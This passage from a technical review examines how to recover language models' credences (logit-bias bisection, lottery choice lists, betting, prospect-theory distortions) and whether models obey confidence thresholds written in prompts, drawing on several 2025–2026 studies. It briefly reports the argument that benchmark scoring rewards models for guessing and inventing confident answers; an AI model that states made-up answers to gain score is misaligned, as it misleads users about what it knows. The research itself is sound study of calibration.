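|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.59 | yes |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.49 | yes |
| 0.875 | 1.95 | −0.36 | no |
| 0.8125 | 1.47 | 0.12 | yes |

The derivation assumes greedy decoding and only two possible replies, each a single token. To restrict the replies, Plaud and colleagues add 50 to the logits of both answer tokens, which leaves the difference between them unchanged but makes every other token vastly less probable. They tested the procedure with 1,000 queries on each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2), using thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. All 4,000 replies were one of the two permitted tokens and matched the answer computed from the model's actual logits. This is strong evidence that the arithmetic works where the setting behaves as described. However, the test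 covered only models whose logits the experimenters could read, and did not include a hosted commercial model.

Forcing a reply hides how little probability the two words may have had in total. It also prevents the model from writing out an argument first, because the bias makes the first token an answer.

The user can bisect the log-odds instead of the probability. Plaud and colleagues test such a search, adapted from work by Carlini and colleagues on extracting hidden logits. It starts with log-odds from −15 to 15. For a ratio of 0.83, five queries narrow the range to about 0.72 to 0.87, which is much wider than the 1/32 that ordinary bisection would give. But the log-odds search can separate 0.99 from 0.9999, which ordinary bisection does only after about seven queries. This is useful for models whose ratios are often close to 0 or 1. Measuring calibration over a set of questions doesn't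 require recovering individual ratios, so one threshold query per question is enough.

### Why a token ratio need not be a calibrated belief

The procedure recovers the Yes–No ratio as accurately as the user likes, but the ratio itself may be a poor guide to how probable the claim is. Plaud and colleagues had models answer A or B, then swapped which letter meant "true". The swap changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral, 19.7 for Llama, 5.6 for Qwen and 4.0 for Gemma. The letters have no bearing on whether a claim is true, so a shift of 20 points is measurement error, and bisecting to within 1/128 under one labelling would give a false impression of precision.

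The team assigned the letters at random for each question so that a bias toward A would tend to cancel out over the dataset. Random assignment can't cancel the bias for a single claim, so someone testing just one would need to run the search under both labellings and average the results, which doubles the number of queries.

The words "Yes" and "No" may have a similar problem. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with correct labels and looked for the cut-off that best separated the two classes. Most models gave "Yes" a high probability, so the best cut-offs were high. Many were close to 0 or 1, apparently because few probabilities fell in between. For a model with a high cut-off, a ratio of 0.83 might be a reason to doubt the claim.

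### Choices between lotteries

In a choice list, one option stays the same while the other improves step by step. The point where someone switches to the improving option shows how much she values the fixed one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a choice list in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* to measure how models interpret verbal expressions of probability. One option offered a stated chance of winning $100, at ten levels from 5% to 95%. The other offered the same $100 with a phrase in place of the number, such as "likely to win $100". They tested 14 phrases on seven models and sampled each choice 256 times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 35,840 choices per model.

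They defined the switching point as the known probability at which the model would pick each option half the time, and estimated it by interpolating between the probabilities they tested. For example, if a model picks the option with known odds in 90 of 256 runs at 75% and in 170 of 256 at 85%, a straight line between these points reaches 128 runs, or half, at about 79.8%.

All the models placed "almost certain" at or near the top, between 83% and 97.5%. For "likely", the switching points ran from 5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, against a human figure of 80%. For "possible", they ran from 4% to 55%, against 60%. Wang and colleagues describe the results as approximately in line with human judgments, which is truer of the order of the phrases than of these numbers. All seven models were below the human figure for both words. They may read the words as weaker than people do or avoid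 options whose odds are not stated, and their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

These numbers measure what the phrases mean to the model, not its credences in factual claims. To measure a credence, the experimenter would replace the phrase with a claim, so that the option pays $100 if the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. The rest of the procedure would stay the same and could fail in the same ways. In an earlier version with longer phrases, Qwen2.5-7B switched back and forth several times as the known odds rose, so it had no single switching point. It also preferred a 15% chance to a prize described as "extremely certain". Wang and colleagues responded by choosing shorter phrases, but an experimenter can't discard factual claims that give messy answers without biasing the results. Also, a list of odds that stops at 95% can't distinguish a credence of 0.96 from one of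 0.999.

### A pilot with fictional stakes

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) let models choose how much to bet instead of varying the odds. Three models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted whether each of six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only made predictions, and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, at even odds, from a starting balance of 1,000,000. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

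| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Overall accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Larger stakes clearly went with better predictions, but part of that pattern may come from timing. The models bet in four rounds and saw the results after each. Accuracy with stakes rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, while the average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round. Total stakes in a round couldn't exceed the bankroll, so the average stake in the first round could be at most about 6,700. Later bets could be larger simply because the models had more coins, and by then the models were also better informed. Comparing stakes within each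 round would show how much of the pattern remains.

A stake is also hard to convert into a probability. At even odds, a bettor who maximizes her expected winnings should stake as much as possible on her surest predictions, so she has little reason to choose medium stakes. A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth on a single even-odds bet stakes the fraction 2c − 1 of it, where c is her credence and is above one half. If her credence is 0.83, she stakes 66%. If a more cautious bettor with the same credence staked half as much, this formula would put her credence at 0.665. Todasco's stakes therefore give a useful ranking of predictions, but not the probability behind each one. He also didn't compare them with stated probabilities, so the pilot doesn't show whether betting reveals anything that asking directly would not.

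### How attitudes to risk distort the number

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, gives a way to calculate these distortions. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a gain of x dollars has the value x^σ, and a probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When σ and γ both equal 1, this reduces to ordinary expected winnings. A loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size. Wang and colleagues estimated the three parameters from choices between 35 pairs of lotteries, again with 256 samples per pair, for a total of 8,960 choices in each condition.

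Suppose an experimenter offers a model either a bet that pays $100 if a claim is true or a guaranteed payment, and raises the payment until the model chooses it. A model with a credence of 0.83 that maximizes expected winnings would switch at $83. For Qwen2.5-32B, Wang and colleagues estimated σ = 0.598 and γ = 0.867. A model with the same credence would switch at about $73 with that σ alone, and at about $67 with both parameters. In the last case, an experimenter who read the payment as a probability would record 0.67 instead of 0.83.

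Bets that can lose money introduce another error. Consider a bet that gains 1 − t if the claim is true and loses t if it is false. Without loss aversion, the model should accept when its credence is above t. With it, and leaving σ and γ at 1, the model accepts when

c / (1 − c) > λ × t / (1 − t).

Loss aversion therefore lowers the recovered log-odds by log λ. At the study's human benchmark of λ = 2.63, a credence of 0.83 would appear as 0.65.

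A model's parameters are not stable enough to estimate once and then use to correct all its choices. Prospect theory did not meet the study's own standards of fit for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical odds with phrases they had matched to those odds, the estimate of λ for Mistral-7B changed from 0.57 to values between 0.01 and 2.26. They had told the models not to calculate expected values, so the distortions may be smaller in models that are free to calculate.

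Mentioning payoffs can change the probability a model states as well as the choice it makes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds through the penalties for errors, as in the mushroom example. They found that small models state a different probability when payoffs are mentioned, even though the evidence is the same. Describing the same payoffs differently can also change the choice, so a probability recovered from one kind of bet may not apply to another.

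### Remedies from economics

Economists who elicit beliefs from people have long faced the same problem, and their simplest remedy is to offer the same prize in both options. When a bet on the claim and a reference lottery both pay $100, the value of $100 cancels out of the comparison, whatever σ is. Probability weighting also cancels if the chooser weights her own credences and the stated odds in the same way. This is a strong reason to prefer reference lotteries to certain payments or bets with losses.

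A mechanism that Edi Karni described in 2009 gets the number in one step. The person reports a probability q, and the experimenter draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is at most q, she gets the bet on the claim. Otherwise she gets a lottery that wins the same prize with probability r. If her credence is c, her chance of winning is

cq + (1 − q²)/2,

which is highest when q equals c. Exaggerating would sometimes leave her with the bet when the lottery had better odds, and understating would do the reverse. A related method, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, uses a scoring rule to set the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of a payment. Someone who wants the prize then has a reason to report honestly whether or not she likes risk.

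Neither method removes a dislike of unknown odds. One check is to run the choice list for the claim and again for its opposite. If the switching points are 0.75 and 0.09, they sum to 0.84 instead of 1. Adding half of the missing 0.16 to each gives 0.83 and 0.17. This correction is right only if the dislike lowers both switching points equally, but a sum below 1 still shows that they need correcting.

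These methods rely on people wanting the prize. A model receives no $100, so the argument for answering honestly applies only if the model chooses as though it wanted the fictional prize. Todasco lists the fictional currency as a limitation of his pilot for a similar reason. The same-prize design is still worth using because it removes known distortions from the comparison, but it can't guarantee an honest answer.

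### Comparing the routes

The query counts below are for one claim. Those for bisection assume four thresholds and an interval of width 1/16.

| Route | Queries | Access needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold written in the prompt | 4, or 12 with a majority of three | Text replies | The model may not apply the number |
| Choice against a reference lottery | 4 by bisection; 2,560 per phrase in the design of Wang and colleagues | Text replies | Dislike of unknown odds, payoff framing |
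| Stake chosen by the model | 1 stake, which gives only a ranking | Text replies | Caution and the size of the bankroll |
| Bias on the "yes" token | 4, or 8 with both labellings | Logit bias, greedy decoding and single-token answers | The token ratio may not match the credence |

Counting sampled answers also needs only text replies, but it takes many more queries than using the bias. At a ratio of 0.83, it takes about 145 samples to bring the standard error down to 1/32, which is the largest possible error of the midpoint after four biased queries. The bias is therefore the most efficient way to recover a token ratio where the interface allows it. A user without that access can start with written thresholds and repeat part of the search with a reference lottery. If the two switching points are far apart, asking at finer thresholds won't show which of them is closer to the model's credence.

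## Whether models apply a threshold stated in the prompt

A search with written thresholds recovers a model's credence only if the model compares that credence with the number in the prompt. Most experiments on this replace the yes or no question with a factual question that the model can either answer or abstain from. The prompt states a threshold t for how sure the model should be before it answers. Answering then counts as a yes to "Is the probability that your answer is correct above t?", and abstaining counts as a no.

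### Stating a confidence target

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented answers partly to how benchmarks score models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Developers who train for high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess. The paper proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the new rule, with a threshold t, in the question.

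The preprint uses the scoring scheme derived earlier, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. It mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which Moon (2026) corrects to 3 in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Anyone who copies the uncorrected prompt will give the model two conflicting thresholds, because a penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 2/3. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 removes the need to calculate a penalty by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. At credence c, answering has an expected score of c and abstaining always scores t, so answering is better when c is above t, the same threshold as in the original scheme.

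Kalai and his co-authors call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when it is at least t confident and abstains otherwise. The model doesn't have to state a probability. An auditor can check for behavioral calibration by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

The published paper includes a case study of four leading models of 2025 on the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. All four abstained more as t rose. Moon quotes their scores on the penalty scale, on which a model that always abstains gets 0:

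| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Each model would have done better by never answering, which scores zero. The average score per question equals coverage × (accuracy − t)/(1 − t), where coverage is the share of questions answered and accuracy is the share of those answers that were right. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 had answered half the questions at t = 0.9, its score would imply that about 70% of its answers were right. But a negative score doesn't prove that a model ignored the threshold, because an overconfident model could lose points even if it answered exactly when its credence exceeded 0.9.

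### Moon's experiment with open models

The wording of such a rule also encourages the model to abstain, so more abstention doesn't prove that the model compared anything with t either. Moon therefore varied the wording and the threshold separately.

In the main set, Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Each model had three checkpoints: the version trained on example answers, the version further trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Half of the 1,000 short questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. When the prompt forbade abstention, the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right, so they should have abstained often when allowed to. Under the published wording at t = 0.75, all 12 scored below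 0, from −1.08 to −0.23.

On 500 of the questions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained. The last three rows come from eight more models that Moon tested as an exploratory check.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Rule and "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
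| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 54 | 59 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Because the models abstained about as often when the prompt asked for only 50% confidence, the 91% alone is not good evidence that they were being suitably careful.

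Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either, where it had plenty of room. In four of the additional models, abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and it rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other wording changes affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. With no threshold and a line allowing it to say "I don't know", it abstained 55% of the time. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that the "I abstain" line worked by naming abstention as a possible reply, not by shortening replies.

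A model can also score well without applying the stated threshold. Under the rule alone at t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33, well above the score for always abstaining, although its abstention barely changed with t. It happened to decline a set of questions that suited that threshold.

### The monotonicity test

An experimenter can't observe a model's credence directly but can check whether its answers are consistent with the threshold rule. If the model's credence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold t, a model that follows the rule cannot decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Declining at 0.75 and answering at 0.9, for example, would require a credence that is both at most 0.75 and above 0.9. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, therefore cannot rise as t rises.

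Given only the rule, the 12 checkpoints failed the coverage test, as their average abstention fell by 5.5 points when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon also compared the decisions on individual questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The share of questions with a forbidden reversal averaged 13.5% and ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had the highest shares, at 30%, 37% and 40%.

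If a model abstained at random 70% of the time at each of the five thresholds, about 71% of questions would show a reversal. OLMo 3's final release abstained about that often and had reversals on 40% of questions, so its decisions were more consistent than chance but far from obeying the rule. A model that abstained at random 5% of the time would have reversals on about 18% of questions. OLMo 2's final release abstained about that rarely and had reversals on only 2.5%, so its decisions were stable. A model must avoid reversals to follow the threshold, but avoiding them doesn't show that it follows the threshold, since a model that ignores t and answers every question has none.

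The shares also depend on what counts as abstaining. Moon used another language model as the main grader, and it often classified replies as giving no answer even though they didn't declare an abstention. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, reversals rose to between 32% and 54% for OLMo 3 and fell to at most 2.3% for the other checkpoints. The evidence for inconsistent decisions is therefore strong for OLMo 3 and weaker for the rest.

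With the "I abstain" line, reversals were rare, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions over three thresholds. A model that followed the rule would also reverse rarely if its credences were very low. OLMo 3's final release declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, and 32% of the answers it would have given were right. It followed the rule if its credence in each of those answers was below one half. But when asked afterwards how likely its answers were to be correct, it stated 90% or more for 93% of them. So the abstentions fit the rule only if these stated probabilities don't express the credences the model had when it abstained.

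### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow the rule because it has no good estimate of its chance of being right, so Moon gave models an estimate. On 50 questions, the prompt included the model's earlier answer, a statement that this answer was correct with a probability of c%, the rule with threshold t, and a question asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare c% with t.

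Moon measured how far the probability of answering fell between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 for values of c between 60 and 85, where the rule requires an answer at the lower threshold and an abstention at the higher one. Moon then subtracted the corresponding fall for c = 20, 40 and 95, where the right decision is the same at both thresholds. The result is 1 for a model that follows the rule perfectly and 0 for one that ignores t. It averaged 0.037 across the 12 checkpoints.

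The measure gives low scores to gradual responses, so a model with exactly the right switching points but a gentle slope could score only 0.22. But the switching points were also wrong. OLMo 3's final release switched at a supplied probability of about 0.55 when the stated threshold was 0.5, 0.64 when it was 0.75, and 0.68 when it was 0.9. Its switching point rose with the threshold, but only by about a third as much as it should have. For Tulu 3, the estimated switching points fell as the threshold rose.

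Some models may not have taken the supplied probability as given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) for the answer about as much weight, so for them the experiment doesn't isolate the comparison with the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only "a candidate answer" in a quiz, the average response rose to 0.18, and to between 0.30 and 0.51 for the Tulu 3 checkpoints. Tulu 3 could apply a threshold to an abstract case to some extent, but much less when the prompt included a real answer.

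Two of the additional models compared a supplied probability with the threshold fairly well even when there was a real answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, on 20 questions each. This ability did not carry over to decisions about their own answers without a supplied probability. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the "I abstain" line.

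### Applying the threshold outside the model

An experimenter can compare the model's confidence with the threshold t instead of asking the model to do so in the prompt. Moon obtained an answer with abstention forbidden and measured P(True) for it. Moon then converted P(True) into a calibrated probability using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve relating P(True) to whether answers were right, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded t. With this method, raising t can't increase coverage, the share of questions with a kept answer, whatever the model does.

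For the main comparison, Moon fitted the curve to the same 500 questions in five parts, so that no question's own label influenced its probability. The next table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last column shows points per question above always abstaining, on the published reward scale.

| t | Method | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Points above always abstaining |
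|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | +0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, with an advantage for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 neither method gained much. Even at 0.5, most of the advantage probably came from answering more questions, because when both methods answered the same number, selecting questions by P(True) was not clearly better than relying on the model's own choices.

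The method also depends on having labelled questions similar to the ones it will be used on. Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where the models knew less. At t = 0.75 the method then answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining, which implies that only about half of its answers were right. It also scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. When Moon fitted the curve on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious, but the method still beat the line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. The choice of curve did not affect how P(True) ranked answers within a dataset. It changed only the cutoff for answering, and the score suffered when that cutoff was too low.

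Using raw P(True) without the conversion is even worse. The external threshold at 0.75 then scored 0.10 below always abstaining, because P(True) was too high for many wrong answers.

### Trying to train the rule

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds by training small sets of additional weights on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training targets came from the external threshold, which has the model answer if the calibrated probability exceeds t and otherwise say "I don't know". Trained only at t = 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, even though 0.3 is more lenient. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. It had apparently learned how to respond near the two training thresholds, rather than a rule that also covered the thresholds between and below them.

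Moon trained a second version on four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). Its coverage fell steadily from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also did much better on the monotonicity test, with reversals on only 0.1% of questions, against 14.6% for the earlier version. It still failed a stricter test that Moon had fixed before the run, mainly because its decisions at unseen thresholds didn't match the external threshold of the same value more closely than they matched other external thresholds. At 0.75 it also scored no better than always abstaining. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because this version also had 50% more training examples and Moon trained it only once.

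In both versions, a harmless instruction removed almost all the abstention that the training had produced. When Moon asked the model to keep its reply to a few words, coverage at t = 0.75 rose from 1% or 5%, depending on the version, to about 93%.

Training the stated probability instead of the decision failed on OLMo 3 for a different reason. Two of three trained versions stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Training its decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 raised their score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, and training its stated probabilities also gave a positive score there. These were single runs on 500 questions, but they show that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't general. Moon's recipe was also light compared with reinforcement learning on scores.

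### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Larger models respond more to a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. It first measured each model's confidence without the option to abstain, by taking the token probability of the chosen option and calibrating it on another 1,000 questions. It then offered abstention as option 5.

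GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its accuracy was 69% on the questions it answered, compared with 64% on the whole set. The confidence that the team had measured earlier predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did. Although this prompt stated no threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

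To test whether confidence causes abstention, the team altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. They first computed the average difference in activity between questions where the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining and questions where it did so only weakly. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 500 new questions cut abstention from about 28% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

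This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can change it, but it is less clear that this something is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from that of the best answer, so the difference they added partly represents a tendency to abstain. The two groups did differ more in the probability of the answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), which favors their interpretation. But the accuracy of the answers given was only 59% at the lowest coverage and 54% at the highest, and we would expect a wider gap if the intervention acted on a good estimate of correctness.

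### Instructed thresholds in larger models

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told each model to rate silently the probability that its answer was correct, answer if this was above T%, and otherwise choose option 5. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Kumaran's team fitted a curve of the form

log-odds of abstaining = (T − T*) / τ, with T* = shift + scale × confidence,

leaving aside a small term for difficulty. T* is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and τ measures how gradual the transition is. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a τ close to 0.

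For GPT-4o, the scale was 1.80, the shift was −97.6 and τ was 31 points. At a confidence of 80%, T* is −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46% even though its confidence was far higher. For questions on which GPT-4o was 80% confident, the curve gives an abstention rate of 24% at a threshold of 10%. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions at that threshold.

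That figure is hard to reconcile with any coherent credences. If one of four options is correct, the most probable has a probability of at least 25%, so an agent that follows the rule should never abstain at a threshold of 10%. The wording of option 5 might partly justify abstaining. Choosing it meant asking for the advice of an oracle model that the prompt described as knowing all the correct answers. The prompt stated no penalty for asking, so a sensible agent might ask whenever it could.

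The stated threshold did affect how often GPT-4o abstained, however. With τ at 31 points, raising T from 50 to 90 adds 1.3 to the log-odds of abstaining, enough to raise abstention from 70% to 89%. In the fitted model, the threshold and GPT-4o's earlier confidence had effects of about the same size. The scale, which is the weight on confidence relative to the threshold, varied widely among the other models: 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. DeepSeek weighted the two almost equally, and its transition was even more gradual than GPT-4o's, with a τ of 39 points.

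Gemma's result depends on the wording of the prompt. With the wording that the other three models received, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80, and the threshold had no significant effect. The team then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that gave 100% abstention at T = 100. The published figures therefore show that a threshold can control Gemma's abstention under a favorable wording, but not how Gemma would respond to a wording that wasn't selected for this purpose.

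### Stated stakes

A prompt can also state payoffs and leave the threshold implicit. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a request for a stated probability, announced payoffs, and short principles about honesty and humility in one prompt. In its main configuration, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the model's credence in its answer is c, answering has an expected payoff of 2c − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when c is above 0.7.

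After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers. By this measure, their prompt improved the models' choice of which questions to answer by an average of 29% over the best alternative with the same coverage, across GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B on PopQA.

A model can choose better which questions to answer and still not follow the payoffs. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. Its answers scored 0.29 on average, less than the 0.4 it would have scored by abstaining, which brought its overall average down to about 0.34 per question. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, which would have scored about 0.45 per question under the same payoffs. Other models responded very differently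 to the plain instruction, with Gemini answering 70% of the questions and Llama 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues find that the payoff for abstaining affects selective answering more than the other parts of the prompt do. This seems to conflict with the results for the 12 open checkpoints, since t in the rule published by Kalai and colleagues is the payoff for abstaining. Moon suggests that both findings can be true if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything but not much to how much.

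Other studies that Moon summarizes also find that models respond weakly to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Jiawei Wang et al., 2026) presents RiskEval and finds that models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty for errors grew. Applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated probabilities gave better scores. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Cheng-Kuang Wu et al., 2025) finds that frontier models did refuse more as penalties grew, but not in the way that would maximize their expected score. The models decided better when the researchers gave them only the decision to make, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

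### Why a stated threshold has so little effect

In the 12 open checkpoints, P(True) was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 66% to 83% of the time, and applying the external threshold to it gave a positive score. So a lack of any usable estimate can't be the whole explanation. But this information may not be available to the model as a number when it decides. Most of the checkpoints stated a probability of 90% or more for nearly every answer, so using their stated probabilities would lead to nearly the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5 as at 0.9.

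A failure to compare the estimate with t explains more of Moon's results. OLMo 3 mostly accepted the probabilities it was given, but its switching point moved only about a third as far as the threshold. When no probability was supplied, the checkpoints answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated probability was above the threshold than when it was below, and this difference disappeared under a simpler grading rule. Kumaran and colleagues' results indicate that some larger models do make the comparison, but loosely and with a bias towards abstaining.

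The threshold might also change the model's estimate. If a prompt that demands 90% confidence makes the model more or less sure of the same answer, a reversal does not show that the model broke the rule. Some such effect is plausible, because Yamin and colleagues found that small models state a different probability when payoffs are mentioned. But the effect would have to be very large to explain OLMo 3's reversals. A model that followed the rule would decline at 0.75 and answer at 0.9 only if changing the threshold, which has nothing to do with the question, raised its credence from at most 0.75 to above 0.9.

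The evidence from GPT-4o doesn't settle whether models apply a threshold stated in the prompt. When Kumaran's team measured the model's confidence again with the threshold in the prompt, the new measurement predicted abstention almost by itself, and the threshold added little. They conclude that the new measurement reflects a decision the model had already made. But the result would look much the same if the threshold had changed the model's estimate, because the probabilities of the answers and of abstaining come from one distribution, and any increase in one must reduce the others. A better test would be to ask for a stated probability in a separate conversation that mentions the threshold but offers no chance to abstain.

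If a search with written thresholds already asks about a fixed set of them, the monotonicity test requires no extra queries. With ten thresholds, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of yes and no contain no reversal. Because a model that ignores the number can also avoid reversals, it helps to include the lottery claims described earlier and check that the answers switch near the claims' known probabilities. The results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 show why these checks are still not enough to trust a model's answers about rivers.

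## Training models to apply a stated threshold

Moon's small fine-tuning trials show that a threshold is hard to teach with worked examples. Most other teams use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them against the known answer, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. If right answers earn points and all other responses score zero, the model learns to answer every question. A fixed penalty λ for wrong answers teaches it to answer when its credence is above λ/(1 + λ), but that threshold stays the same whatever level of caution the user wants.

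In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each of six penalties, using logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. It is hard to train the model out of that state, because when every response is an abstention, they all score 0 and there is no better response to reinforce.

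When the prompt states a threshold t, the model needs a single policy that changes with t. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on a third of its questions, 70% on another third and 15% on the rest, and that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The table gives the average score per question.

| Policy | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 | −1.13 |
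| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the surest third | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Follow the threshold | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Always answering earns points at a threshold of 0.5 but scores worse than always abstaining at the higher thresholds. However, a model can get most of the available reward by ignoring the threshold t and answering only the third of questions it is most confident about, so training only weakly rewards using t.

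Mohamadi and his co-authors found much the same when they trained one Qwen3.5-4B model on mathematics problems with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The two kinds of training are equivalent for a model that ignores the prompt, because its expected reward depends only on the average penalty.

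A trained model should count as applying a stated threshold t only if its behavior changes with t, even for thresholds and wordings absent from training, and more than a fraction t of its answers are correct. Accuracy alone is a weak check on easy questions, since a model that gets 95% of them right passes at t = 0.9 even if it answers every question regardless of the threshold.

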